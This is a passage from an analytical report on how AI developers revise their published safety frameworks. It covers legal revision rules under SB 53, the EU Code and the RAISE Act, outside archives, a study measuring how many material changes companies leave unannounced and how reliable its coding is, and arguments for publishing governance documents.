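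Comparisons also work badly when a company reorganises the whole document. METR restructured and renumbered its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, between the August and November editions, so matching passages don't always sit next to each other in the side-by-side comparison. After a rewrite on that scale, coloured text would help less than a table showing whether the company had kept, changed, moved or dropped each old commitment.

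### The rules on revision

Under the section of California's SB 53 reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must clearly and conspicuously publish the modified framework and a justification for the change within 30 days.

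That section does not require the company to keep the old text online, publish a comparison or list what changed. Zhu points out that the act also does not define "material". Because of the 30 days, a company could follow a new rule for almost a month while the public was still reading the old one.

The EU Code of Practice requires a better record, but fewer people can see it. A company that signs the safety and security chapter must assess its framework at least every twelve months. Each update must include a version number, the date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. The company must give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office can therefore collect every version and compare them itself, while the public gets a summary at most.

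The Code does require signatories to keep previous versions of a different document, the technical documentation for each model, until ten years after the model goes on the market (*Code of Practice*, unofficial edition by Zacherl, 2025). This documentation is for the AI Office and for businesses that build on the model, although the Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of it.

The Code's word "how" arguably also allows a vague description of what changed in a framework. A company could write that it had made its testing requirements more flexible without saying which tests had become optional. Zhu argues for a duty to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A marked-up comparison would satisfy the duty Zhu proposes, but given the two unclear changes in version 3.1, it would be better to require a list as well.

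New York has copied California's rule. Its governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that large developers will have to review their frameworks every year and publish any material modification, and a justification for it, within 30 days.

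Illinois modelled its framework duty on California's and probably has a similar rule on revisions, though the duty does not begin until 2028. Auditors will need dated versions for the state's annual audit. If a company changes its framework in June, the auditor has to check the first half of the year against the old version and the second half against the new one.

Anthropic has set itself a tighter deadline than California's. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to publish any new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. It also promises to keep the current version on its website, but doesn't promise the same for old versions. They are there too, but under this wording Anthropic could take them down without breaking the policy. It does promise to keep past editions of its safety roadmaps available.

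The Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses to meet its duties under SB 53, has a looser deadline. Anthropic commits to a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. SB 53 does not mention changelogs, but it requires a company to comply with its own framework, so California's attorney general could presumably enforce this commitment.

### How companies account for their revisions

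By September 2026, seven of the twelve companies with frameworks had published at least two labelled versions, which gave Zhu 19 revisions to compare. The other five (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) had published only one.

| Company | Labelled versions | How it accounted for its revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | Marked-up comparisons for five, itemised changelogs for two, an announcement post for one |
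| xAI | 5 | No account found for any of the four |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | Announcement posts for two, a list inside the document for the latest |
| OpenAI | 2 | A list of twelve items in an appendix |
| Meta | 2 | A changelog in an appendix |
| Microsoft | 2 | A changelog of six items in an appendix |
| Naver | 2 | A prose explanation in the new document and a press release |

Anthropic has published comparisons for five of its eight revisions. Zhu's text gives the number of revisions as seven, but the study's table lists eight, as does Anthropic's website. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as the latest and provided its effective date and a comparison.

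The record for version 3.4 comes closest to having all five parts. Besides the comparison, Anthropic published a numbered list of five changes and explained most of them. Under one of these changes, Anthropic must now share its fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of with all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic says some information is sensitive enough to restrict further inside a growing company. Readers can see what changed, in which direction and why, even if they disagree with the change.

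Anthropic documented its largest revision, version 3.0, much less well. This version dropped the promise to pause, but Anthropic published no comparison with the previous text. The changelog entry describes "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to Anthropic's announcement post for a summary and the reasoning. A comparison might have been hard to read because so much of the text was new, but Anthropic should then have published a table of the old commitments, and it didn't. The entry falls short of the current promise to record the differences in the changelog.

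A company's own accounts of a revision can differ. In April 2026, Anthropic said on its website that version 3.1 made two minor updates, neither of which significantly changed the substance. In the policy's changelog, it lists a third point, about how it uses internal feedback on its risk reports, and acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold for automated research. The two accounts don't flatly contradict each other, but someone who read only the website would have thought the changes were smaller. The marked-up comparison lets readers check both accounts against the text.

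Anthropic also covers its revisions in a third place, the *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. This suits readers who look at the policy only a few times a year, because they can see the combined effect of several small revisions.

Anthropic also keeps an archive of former safety goals, which could be a good model for tracking firmer commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists each goal with its original wording, the date Anthropic set it and its outcome. For example, on 19 February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined, with a target date of 1 January 2027. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. Because the archive keeps the original wording,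 readers can check whether Anthropic met the goal it had set or an easier version of it.

OpenAI's list of twelve items covers the changes from the first, "beta" version of the Preparedness Framework to the April 2025 version. OpenAI has apparently not published a new version since, though it announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework. But it has introduced new standing rules. Constantin reported that OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The monitoring is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

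That requirement would fit naturally in a safety framework, but OpenAI announced it separately. A reader who checks only the framework's version history would conclude that nothing had changed since April 2025. Readers can use a version history to track a company's standing rules only if the company puts those rules in the versioned document.

Microsoft and Meta both use changelogs, but the entries vary in quality. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how its framework might need improvement, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. The changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers can't tell from it that the discussions had become less frequent. When Meta weakened its ban on releasing high-risk models, its changelog quoted both the old wording and the new. Quoting both takes little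 extra space and lets readers judge for themselves whether a commitment became weaker or stronger.

xAI labels its versions by date but has published no account of any revision that Zhu could find. The most recent, on 30 June 2026, replaced the numerical limit on dishonesty with a qualitative test. SB 53 was in force by then. If xAI is a large frontier developer, this document is its framework under the act and the modification was material, xAI had to publish a justification by 30 July.

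That doesn't establish a violation. The act does not specify what form a justification must take, and xAI may have published one somewhere Zhu did not look. But California's attorney general could settle the question fairly easily by asking xAI where the justification is. Settling most other alleged breaches of SB 53 would require evidence about what happened inside a company.

### Files that change or disappear

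A version label is only reliable if the text under it stays the same. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file containing its framework but still called it version 1.1. Among other edits, Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, so the framework no longer covered models that equalled the frontier, only those that exceeded it. Meta also changed its ban on releasing a model, which had depended on whether the model helped bring about "a catastrophic outcome", to depend on "a threat scenario" instead.

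Two people could therefore quote different rules from version 1.1 of Meta's framework and both be right. Any later changelog that lists changes "since version 1.1" would also be unclear about which of the two texts it starts from.

Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under an unchanged label, and judged only Meta's to contain material changes. Most of the others made minor corrections. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft fixed some garbled words in a file. Companies shouldn't have to issue a new version number for every typo, but they could at least note the replacement, as Google DeepMind did when it added a page to its framework to record a corrected link.

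Readers can detect such replacements with a digital fingerprint. Zhu ran every file through SHA-256, a standard calculation that turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a different string. If companies published the string beside each version, anyone could check whether their copy matched the original and notice if the company had swapped the file.

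When a company withdraws an earlier version, readers know that it existed but can't consult it. Anthropic has issued four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, dated 19 December 2025 and 2 March, 8 June and 24 July 2026. Zhu found only the latest on the portal where Anthropic hosts the document.

The changelog in that version describes all three revisions but does not make up for the missing texts. In March, for example, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four of the framework's risk categories to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Without the December text, outsiders can't tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

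The missing texts could also matter legally. Anthropic changed its definition of automated research in the Responsible Scaling Policy on 8 July but did not update the compliance framework to match until 24 July. For those 16 days, California could enforce only the definition in the framework's June version, which is no longer on the portal. The attorney general could presumably subpoena that version, but a journalist or researcher would need to find a copy that someone had saved.

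Anthropic may have removed the old files for an innocent reason, such as to stop people relying on an outdated one. A clear "superseded" label would also prevent that, and Anthropic already does this with the Responsible Scaling Policy. That voluntary policy has a much better public history than the document the state can enforce.

### Documents on model behaviour

OpenAI has also kept a fuller record of its Model Spec, a document outside its safety framework that it first published in May 2024. OpenAI gives each release a date and its own web address, and keeps the source text in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code. GitHub can display every difference between two releases, so readers don't depend on OpenAI to prepare a comparison.

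The repository shows the combined result of the edits between two releases, but not necessarily who wanted each edit or why. Its owner can also delete it or rewrite its history, though that would be hard to do unnoticed with a popular document, since other people keep copies.

Anthropic's constitution changed more abruptly. Anthropic published a list of principles for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a long document, in a different style, that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. A marked-up comparison of the two would show almost no shared text, even where an idea survived. Anthropic said it expected to revise the new document and would keep an up-to-date version on its website. Like the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, this covers the current text but not earlier ones.

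Effective dates are less informative for these documents than for safety frameworks. A company can follow a new safety rule from the day it takes effect, but the company shapes a model's behaviour largely through training, so a model in use today may have been trained on an older version. To judge a model fairly, readers need to know which version the company used to train it, so the version history should list the models trained on each version as well as its effective date.

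### Outside archives

Outsiders can preserve texts that companies replace. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, automatically saves dated copies of web pages, and anyone can ask it to save a particular page. Zhu obtained 14 files from it and 35 from the companies themselves. The Archive is probably the best place to look for a file that a company has replaced without comment.

However, the Internet Archive only has copies of a page from the days when a person or program saved it. If a company changes a document twice between two saves, the archive misses the version in between. The dates of the copies also give only a range for when a change happened. A saved page may link to a document that the archive never saved, and the archive generally can't get into a portal that requires visitors to register or request access.

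Open Terms Archive regularly checks a fixed list of documents. A legal clinic at Sciences Po in Paris maintains its generative AI collection, which began on 26 September 2023. By September 2025, the collection was checking 122 documents from 40 services twice a day, often enough to date most changes to within about half a day. Volunteers can also write short memos explaining what a significant change means for users.

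The collection tracks the terms that services set for their users, so it is more useful for usage policies than for safety frameworks. It covers English-language terms for services available in the EU, and its server is in London, so it could miss wording that a company shows only to visitors elsewhere. Tracking can also break, for example when a company redesigns a page, and the project asks volunteers to help restore it. A change made during such a gap would appear late, or not at all if the company reversed it before tracking resumed.

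The Midas Project, the watchdog group that challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced edits. The log saves readers from sifting through thousands of trivial differences, but they rely on the group's choice of documents and its view of which edits matter. The group also campaigns against some of these companies, so it makes sense to check an important entry against the old and new texts.

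Zhu has released the study's collection of frameworks, with a fingerprint for each file. The collection fills some, but not all, of the gaps in the other archives. It includes the July 2026 version of Anthropic's compliance framework, but not the three texts that Anthropic had already withdrawn.

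## How much of a revision a reader can see

An archive of old versions mainly helps people willing to compare two long documents clause by clause. Most readers will probably read the company's changelog or announcement post instead, so what they learn depends on how fully the company described its changes. Zhu measured how complete these descriptions were for safety frameworks by finding every material change in a revision and checking whether someone who read only the company's account would know about it.

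### How the count works

Zhu traced commitments through 12 of the 19 revisions in the collection and counted 710, including new ones. A commitment here is a statement that the company will follow some practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu left out six Anthropic revisions, including all five with marked-up comparisons, and one Google DeepMind revision.

Zhu matched each commitment in the old text with its counterpart in the new one to see whether the company had kept it, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, how much the company discloses, or what must follow from a given result. Changing "will" to "may" was therefore material, but renumbering a threshold was not. Dropping an item from a list that begins with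 "for example" was not material either, but dropping one from a list that begins with "including" was, because the company had promised to cover everything it named.

Each material change then got one of three codes, depending on what the company had published about the revision:

- **Announced:** a reader of the company's account would learn that this commitment changed, and in which direction. Meta's changelog entry on its release ban, which quotes the old and new wording, is an example.
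- **Partially announced:** the company mentioned the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" its review schedule, without adding that reviews would become less frequent.
- **Silent:** the company published an account but did not mention even the group. OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing. Only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation survives in the 2025 version, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog covers the change.

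The silent revision rate comes in two forms, which differ in how they treat partial announcements:

> strict rate = (partially announced + silent) ÷ all material changes
>
> lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind made 27 material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its framework. It announced 14 of them, partially announced 10 by raising the subject without saying what it had changed, and left out 3. The strict rate of unannounced changes includes the partial announcements and is 13/27, or 48%. The lenient rate includes only the 3 changes left out and is 3/27, or 11%.

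### What companies leave out

That revision had the lowest rates of the eight for which Zhu could calculate them.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
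| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

A reader who relied on the companies' accounts would have learned what happened to a little over a third of the commitments that changed. They would have found a hint about another third and nothing about the rest.

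The other four revisions that Zhu traced are xAI's. They contain 88 material changes, but xAI published no account to compare them with, so Zhu left them out of both rates. Leaving them out makes the industry look better than it should, because publishing no account gives readers the least information. Counting xAI's changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

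Longer accounts are not necessarily more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was about 14,000 words long and still had a strict rate of 67%, while DeepMind covered version 3.1 better in 358 words. Zhu suggests that the number of separate items a company lists matters more than length, and the strict rate did tend to be lower where companies listed more items (a rank correlation of −0.58). But this is weak evidence, because there are only eight revisions and the correlation almost disappears (−0.13) if one divides the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover. Itemised accounts also did slightly better than prose ones, at 61% against 70%, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

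The rates also depend on how finely the text is divided. If a company describes a group of changes in one vague line, splitting a commitment into three turns one unannounced change into three. To reduce this effect, Zhu repeated the count by section of the document, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. This lowers the unannounced share to 49% on the strict reading and 20% on the lenient one. The test is generous to companies, since a section can count as announced even if several changes in it were not.

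A bigger limitation, I​n practice, is that every change counts the same.

The rate counts every change equally, whether it drops the promise to pause or rewords an audit clause. A company that openly discussed its one important change but skipped forty small ones would get a very low score, so the rate measures completeness, not candour about what matters most. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped the promise to pause, but did not mention that it had also stopped promising to keep a list of worrying capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

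Since January 2026, SB 53 has required companies to justify material changes. The strict rate was 60% across the three revisions before that date and 67% across the five after it. This doesn't show that the law failed or made things worse, because the two groups contain different companies. OpenAI is only in the earlier group, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver are only in the later one. Of the two companies in both groups, Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67% and DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. A company can also justify a revision without listing what changed, so there was little reason to expect the law to lower this rate.

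### Whether companies announce weakenings less often

Zhu found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. These figures include xAI, because judging the direction of a change doesn't require a company's account. Weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions, and the overall share stays between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out.

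The 306 changes exclude 173 commitments that companies added, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision. Counting these, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Some of the new commitments may be weak, but others may matter more than the existing ones. The 75% share of weakenings among the 306 changes therefore doesn't show that frameworks became 75% weaker, or even that they became weaker overall.

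Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, which happened 54 times. Without these mixed cases, the weakened share is 70%, and if they all count as strengthenings, it is about 58%. So companies loosened existing commitments more often than they tightened them, but the size of the imbalance depends a lot on how the mixed cases are counted.

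The more troubling result is about visibility. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading the difference nearly vanishes, at 33% against 30%. Splitting the changes by code shows why:

| Direction of change | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated (187) | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) |
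| Strengthened (54) | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) |

Companies were about as likely to leave out a change that weakened a commitment as one that strengthened it. When they did mention a change, they were less likely to make its direction clear if it weakened the commitment.

This can happen when a company describes a whole group of changes in flattering terms. DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability thresholds in version 3.0. Under Zhu's rules, a definition that became stricter would count as announced, because it fits that description. The threshold for AI research lost its numerical example in the same revision, so that change counts as only partially announced. A reader might be worse off than with no mention at all, since "sharpened" suggests the opposite of what happened to that threshold.

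Zhu discusses two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first is that people who write a changelog may record the themes they had in mind and miss the individual commitments that changed with them. That would explain why accounts have gaps, but not why the gaps favour the company. The second is that organisations tend to present outsiders with a structure that looks better than what they do. Zhu thinks this fits the pattern better but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. Staff who worked hard on a new safeguard may simply be keener to write about it.

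The statistical evidence that weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings is moderate. The standard test gives a p-value of 0.022, but it treats all the changes as independent, even though the same people usually described dozens of them in one document. Comparing whole revisions avoids this problem. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, but eight coin tosses would produce a split at least that lopsided about 7% of the time. Four of those seven revisions also contained four strengthenings or fewer.

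### How reliable the coding is

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model did the first pass under Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. The same model then repeated the coding three times. Zhu re-examined 249 rows where a repeat differed from the existing codes. Zhu then had new instances of the model recode those rows without seeing the answers, and reviewed the remaining disagreements. Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty.

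Those two models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on what had happened to the commitment. They scored above 0.9 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, which is below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

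Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The strict rate and the whole difference between weakenings and strengthenings depend on that boundary. The difference remained after Zhu's corrections but shrank from 25 percentage points to 18. I am inclined to treat it as probable but not established.

 

The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after the re-examination, mainly because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, since it treats those two codes alike. If only one number is quoted, the strict rate is probably the better choice, with an explanation that it includes partial announcements.

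Agreement between Claude models shows that they apply the rules consistently, but they could all make the same mistakes. Anthropic also makes Claude, and its revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes behind the rates. Anthropic's strict rate is 62% and the other companies' combined rate is 66%, so I see no obvious sign of favouritism, but a second human coder would be more reassuring.

Some codes are debatable. Zhu lists the change to Anthropic's pause promise in version 2.0 as a silent weakening, because a sentence about pausing became one about acting "promptly to reduce interim risk". Williams and Freund, in their GovAI assessment, wrote that the same version kept the promise, and another clause in version 2.2 still required Anthropic to pause some training. A reader who compares versions sentence by sentence can miss a promise that remains elsewhere in the document.

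The missing "2x" in DeepMind's threshold is another difficult case, because DeepMind had introduced the figure with "e.g." and Zhu's rules generally treat such examples as immaterial. But the old threshold covered a model that could accelerate AI development, and the new one covers only a model that has already been used to do so. Zhu's verdict that the threshold was weakened is therefore reasonable even if we ignore the missing figure.

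Marked-up comparisons automatically get a rate of zero because they show every edit, but this is a more lenient test than the one Zhu applied to prose accounts. Anthropic never stated a direction for two of the five material changes in its version 3.1. Under Zhu's standard, those two would be partially announced and the strict rate would be 40%, the same rate that Anthropic's two written summaries get without the comparison. The comparison still helps, because it reveals a change that both summaries omitted and lets readers check the wording.

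Zhu had no comparison group either. Nobody has calculated the same rate for bank policies or aviation manuals, so 64% could be unusually bad or normal for a corporate document.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu calls the proposed duty to list each material change and its direction an "enumeration duty". It would require more of companies than SB 53 or the EU Code does.

The silent changes are all in published documents, and Zhu traced them with the help of a language model that anyone could use, so one could object that a list of changes is unnecessary. A list would spare thousands of readers from repeating that work, but its main benefit is probably that the company would have to state publicly what it changed. If a company labels a looser rule "stronger", or omits it from a list that is supposed to be complete, outsiders can point to a specific false statement. In California, such a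 statement might also break SB 53's ban on misleading the public about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

A company could still comply in form only. Zhu's own example is a company that marks every edit and leaves readers to find the ones that matter. Companies would have other options too:

- Combine several changes into one entry, such as "updated testing provisions".
- Call a change a clarification and leave it out, since SB 53 does not define "material".
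- List everything in document order, so that the end of a promise to pause appears halfway down 86 entries.
- Move a commitment into a document that the duty does not cover, and then weaken it there.

Lawmakers could prevent most of this by requiring one entry per commitment, with the old and new wording side by side. Deleted commitments would also need entries, stating where they went if they survive elsewhere. Many changes make a commitment stricter in some ways and looser in others, so each entry should describe both instead of using a single label of "stronger" or "weaker". The company could also list the changes with the largest practical effect first, although that would again rely on its own judgment.

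Somebody would have to check the lists. The EU's AI Office is well placed to do so because it already receives every update from companies that sign the Code, and Zhu points out that it could calculate each company's silent revision rate now. Checking a sample of changed clauses would be enough to show fairly quickly whether a company was leaving things out.

Listing every material change and its direction looks like a modest amount of work, since the twelve revisions that Zhu traced averaged 40 material changes each. The benefit is harder to estimate, because no company has published a complete list of this kind and nobody has tested how much more readers would understand from one.

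### Scoring one version at a time

Most other research on these documents grades a framework as it stands on a given date. The most detailed example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scores all twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Frameworks receive between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and firm promises score higher than discretionary ones. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would have scored 54%.

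These scores measure whether a company has written down a suitable commitment, not whether the commitment is well designed or whether the company keeps it. A company can earn points for having a threshold even if it is far too high. The criteria are also deliberately ambitious, so a score of 34% doesn't mean Anthropic manages a third of its risks. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a research organisation that helped G42 write the third-ranked framework, and they disclose this connection.

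Scores like these could track revisions if someone applied the same criteria to every version. A change from "will" to "may" should lower the score. But the total can stay about the same when a company drops one commitment and adds another of similar weight. Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, so it includes credit for a pause commitment that Anthropic has since dropped.

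Stelling and colleagues compared versions for the two companies that revised their frameworks during the study. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Between versions 2.0 and 3.0, DeepMind made its monitoring plans less specific, allowed comparisons with competitors' risks to influence release decisions, and replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function".

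All the changes in these two comparisons lowered a score. Zhu's fuller count for the same revisions is more mixed. xAI weakened 17 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 7, while DeepMind weakened 17, strengthened 7 and added 8. Weakenings outnumbered strengthenings in both studies, but the studies are not fully independent, because Zhu used examples from the earlier one to calibrate the coding.

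The comparison also shows that in August 2025 xAI removed the specific capability thresholds its draft framework had contained. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. A silent revision rate gives this removal no more weight than the removal of a threshold that no model is near.

The studies differ on Anthropic's version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues cite it as an example of transparent revision because Anthropic published extensive reasons for it. Zhu found that Anthropic did not fully announce two-thirds of the changes. Both can be right, since a company can explain its main decision well and still leave readers unaware of most of what it changed.

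### Broader measures of transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known index of openness among AI companies, has little to do with revisions. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to water use. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

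Some indicators that sound relevant do not cover changes to a company's safety framework. "Change log" and "versioning protocol" refer to the model. A company earns the "risk thresholds" point by disclosing its thresholds, so it could loosen every one of them and keep the point.

The fall in the average is also hard to interpret, because part of it may reflect a harder test and a different group of companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that the index changed its original indicators for the first time in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, adds that the team made several of them harder to satisfy. The team also scored some companies for the first time and gathered the information itself for six that did not submit a report.

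Individual reversals are better evidence than a comparison of two averages. In 2024, but not in 2025, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, and no change of indicator can explain the difference. Tracking one disclosure over time is also closer to what Zhu did.

Privacy policies offer a longer record of how AI companies edit their documents. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of policies from nine companies, along with supplementary documents from those companies, Google and Meta. Software matched the sentences in each version with the most similar ones in the next and found 3,463 edits. Two of the researchers then sorted the edits by subject and agreed 93% of the time. The human checking was stronger than in Zhu's study, but the task was easier,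 because deciding whether a sentence is about data collection takes less judgment than deciding whether a promise became weaker.

The number of edits is a poor measure of their importance. OpenAI once added the word "only" to a sentence about storing personal information, which Tao and colleagues consider a real tightening of the rule. Other edits made the policies vaguer. For example, OpenAI replaced references to California's privacy law with "local law", perhaps so that one passage could cover several states.

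Companies also moved material out of their main policies. In February 2025, xAI put its section on European privacy rights into a separate addendum. A reader who tracked only the main policy would have seen a deletion, although the rights still existed. Safety frameworks have the same problem. Zhu found that companies had moved eight commitments elsewhere, six of them silently on the strict reading.

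Tao and colleagues did not check the edits against what the companies told users, so their study can't show how many edits were silent. But their collection could supply the comparison group that Zhu lacked. Companies often send users a notice when a privacy policy changes. A researcher could compare those notices with the edits to see whether the same companies describe changes to their privacy policies more fully than changes to their safety frameworks.

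## The case for publication

People who want AI companies to publish their governance documents, including old versions, mostly give four reasons. First, outsiders can catch a company that breaks its promises. Second, staff can hold executives to rules the public has seen. Third, rivals can match each other's limits, and lawmakers can learn from them. Fourth, it would be harder for a few people inside a company to secretly change whom its AI serves.

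### Catching broken promises

The most common argument has four steps:

1. Companies sometimes break safety promises, especially when keeping one would delay a product.
2. They do this less often if they expect someone to notice and object.
3. Outsiders can notice a breach only if they know what the company promised.
4. Companies should therefore publish their promises.

To check whether a company kept a promise, outsiders need to know what it promised. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the Midas Project could make its allegation only because it could read the clause in OpenAI's framework. But outsiders also need to know what the company did, and a company can publish its promises without disclosing that. Two attempts to grade companies show how far outsiders can get with public documents alone.

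The main promise in Seoul was easy to check because it was a promise to publish. After the 10 February 2025 deadline, The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group also found that all the risk thresholds were vague, even those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

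The letter grades are a campaign group's opinion of the frameworks, but anyone can confirm that a company hasn't published one. The tracker provides less evidence that exposure changes companies' behaviour. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December, so the failing grades apparently didn't lead any other company to publish one that year. The deadline may have had more effect, since most of the twelve frameworks came out between the Seoul summit and the spring of 2025.

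Most of the promises to the White House in 2023 were about conduct, which is much harder to check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and used them to score each of the 16 companies that had signed. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently made all 480 judgments and agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

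The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed last, scored lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%.

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where eleven companies got zero and none got more than two-thirds. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. Only 17% is consistent with these scores, because the average would be 21% even if the other five companies had all scored two-thirds.

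A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. The companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, and some have good reasons to keep their security practices private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. Their scores are therefore better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how well they keep their commitments.

A point doesn't prove much either if the promise is vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The White House text did not define what protecting children required, so the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other actions conflicted with them.

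Companies should publish evidence that they are keeping their promises along with the promises themselves. Wang and colleagues suggest, for example, that a company could report what it has done to meet each part of a commitment six months after making it. The reports that SB 53 requires at each model release provide some of this evidence. Without it, publishing a promise mainly helps outsiders catch breaches that are public by nature, such as a missed deadline, and cases where a company's own documents contradict each other.

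### Holding leaders to their own rules

The second argument is that employees, who see much more of a company's conduct than outsiders do, are more likely to object to a breach if they can point to a rule their executives have publicly endorsed. Executives would also find such a rule harder to ignore or quietly rewrite, so it should constrain a company even if no outsider ever checks whether the company follows it.

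Publication makes it easier for employees to report breaches to people outside the company, even though employees can usually read the internal rules already. An employee who wants to complain about a breach of an unpublished rule has to reveal the rule too, which may itself be a firing offence. If the rule is public, the employee only has to reveal the breach. In California, a rule in the published framework also has legal force, so reporting a breach of it means reporting a violation of the law.

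OpenAI's employees seem to have lacked this kind of leverage before the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October 2026 about two employees who had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the lawmakers, who cited The New York Times, the executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule.

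If a published rule had clearly required that monitoring, the employees could have alleged a breach instead of arguing about priorities. The executives might or might not have acted differently, but ignoring the warning would have been legally riskier.

#### Whistleblowing policies

Employees also need to know what happens to them if they speak up. A whistleblowing policy sets out who can report a concern, to whom, and how the company protects people who report from retaliation. A noncompliance policy covers the narrower case where the company may have broken its own safety framework. Publishing these policies lets outsiders look for gaps and job seekers compare employers.

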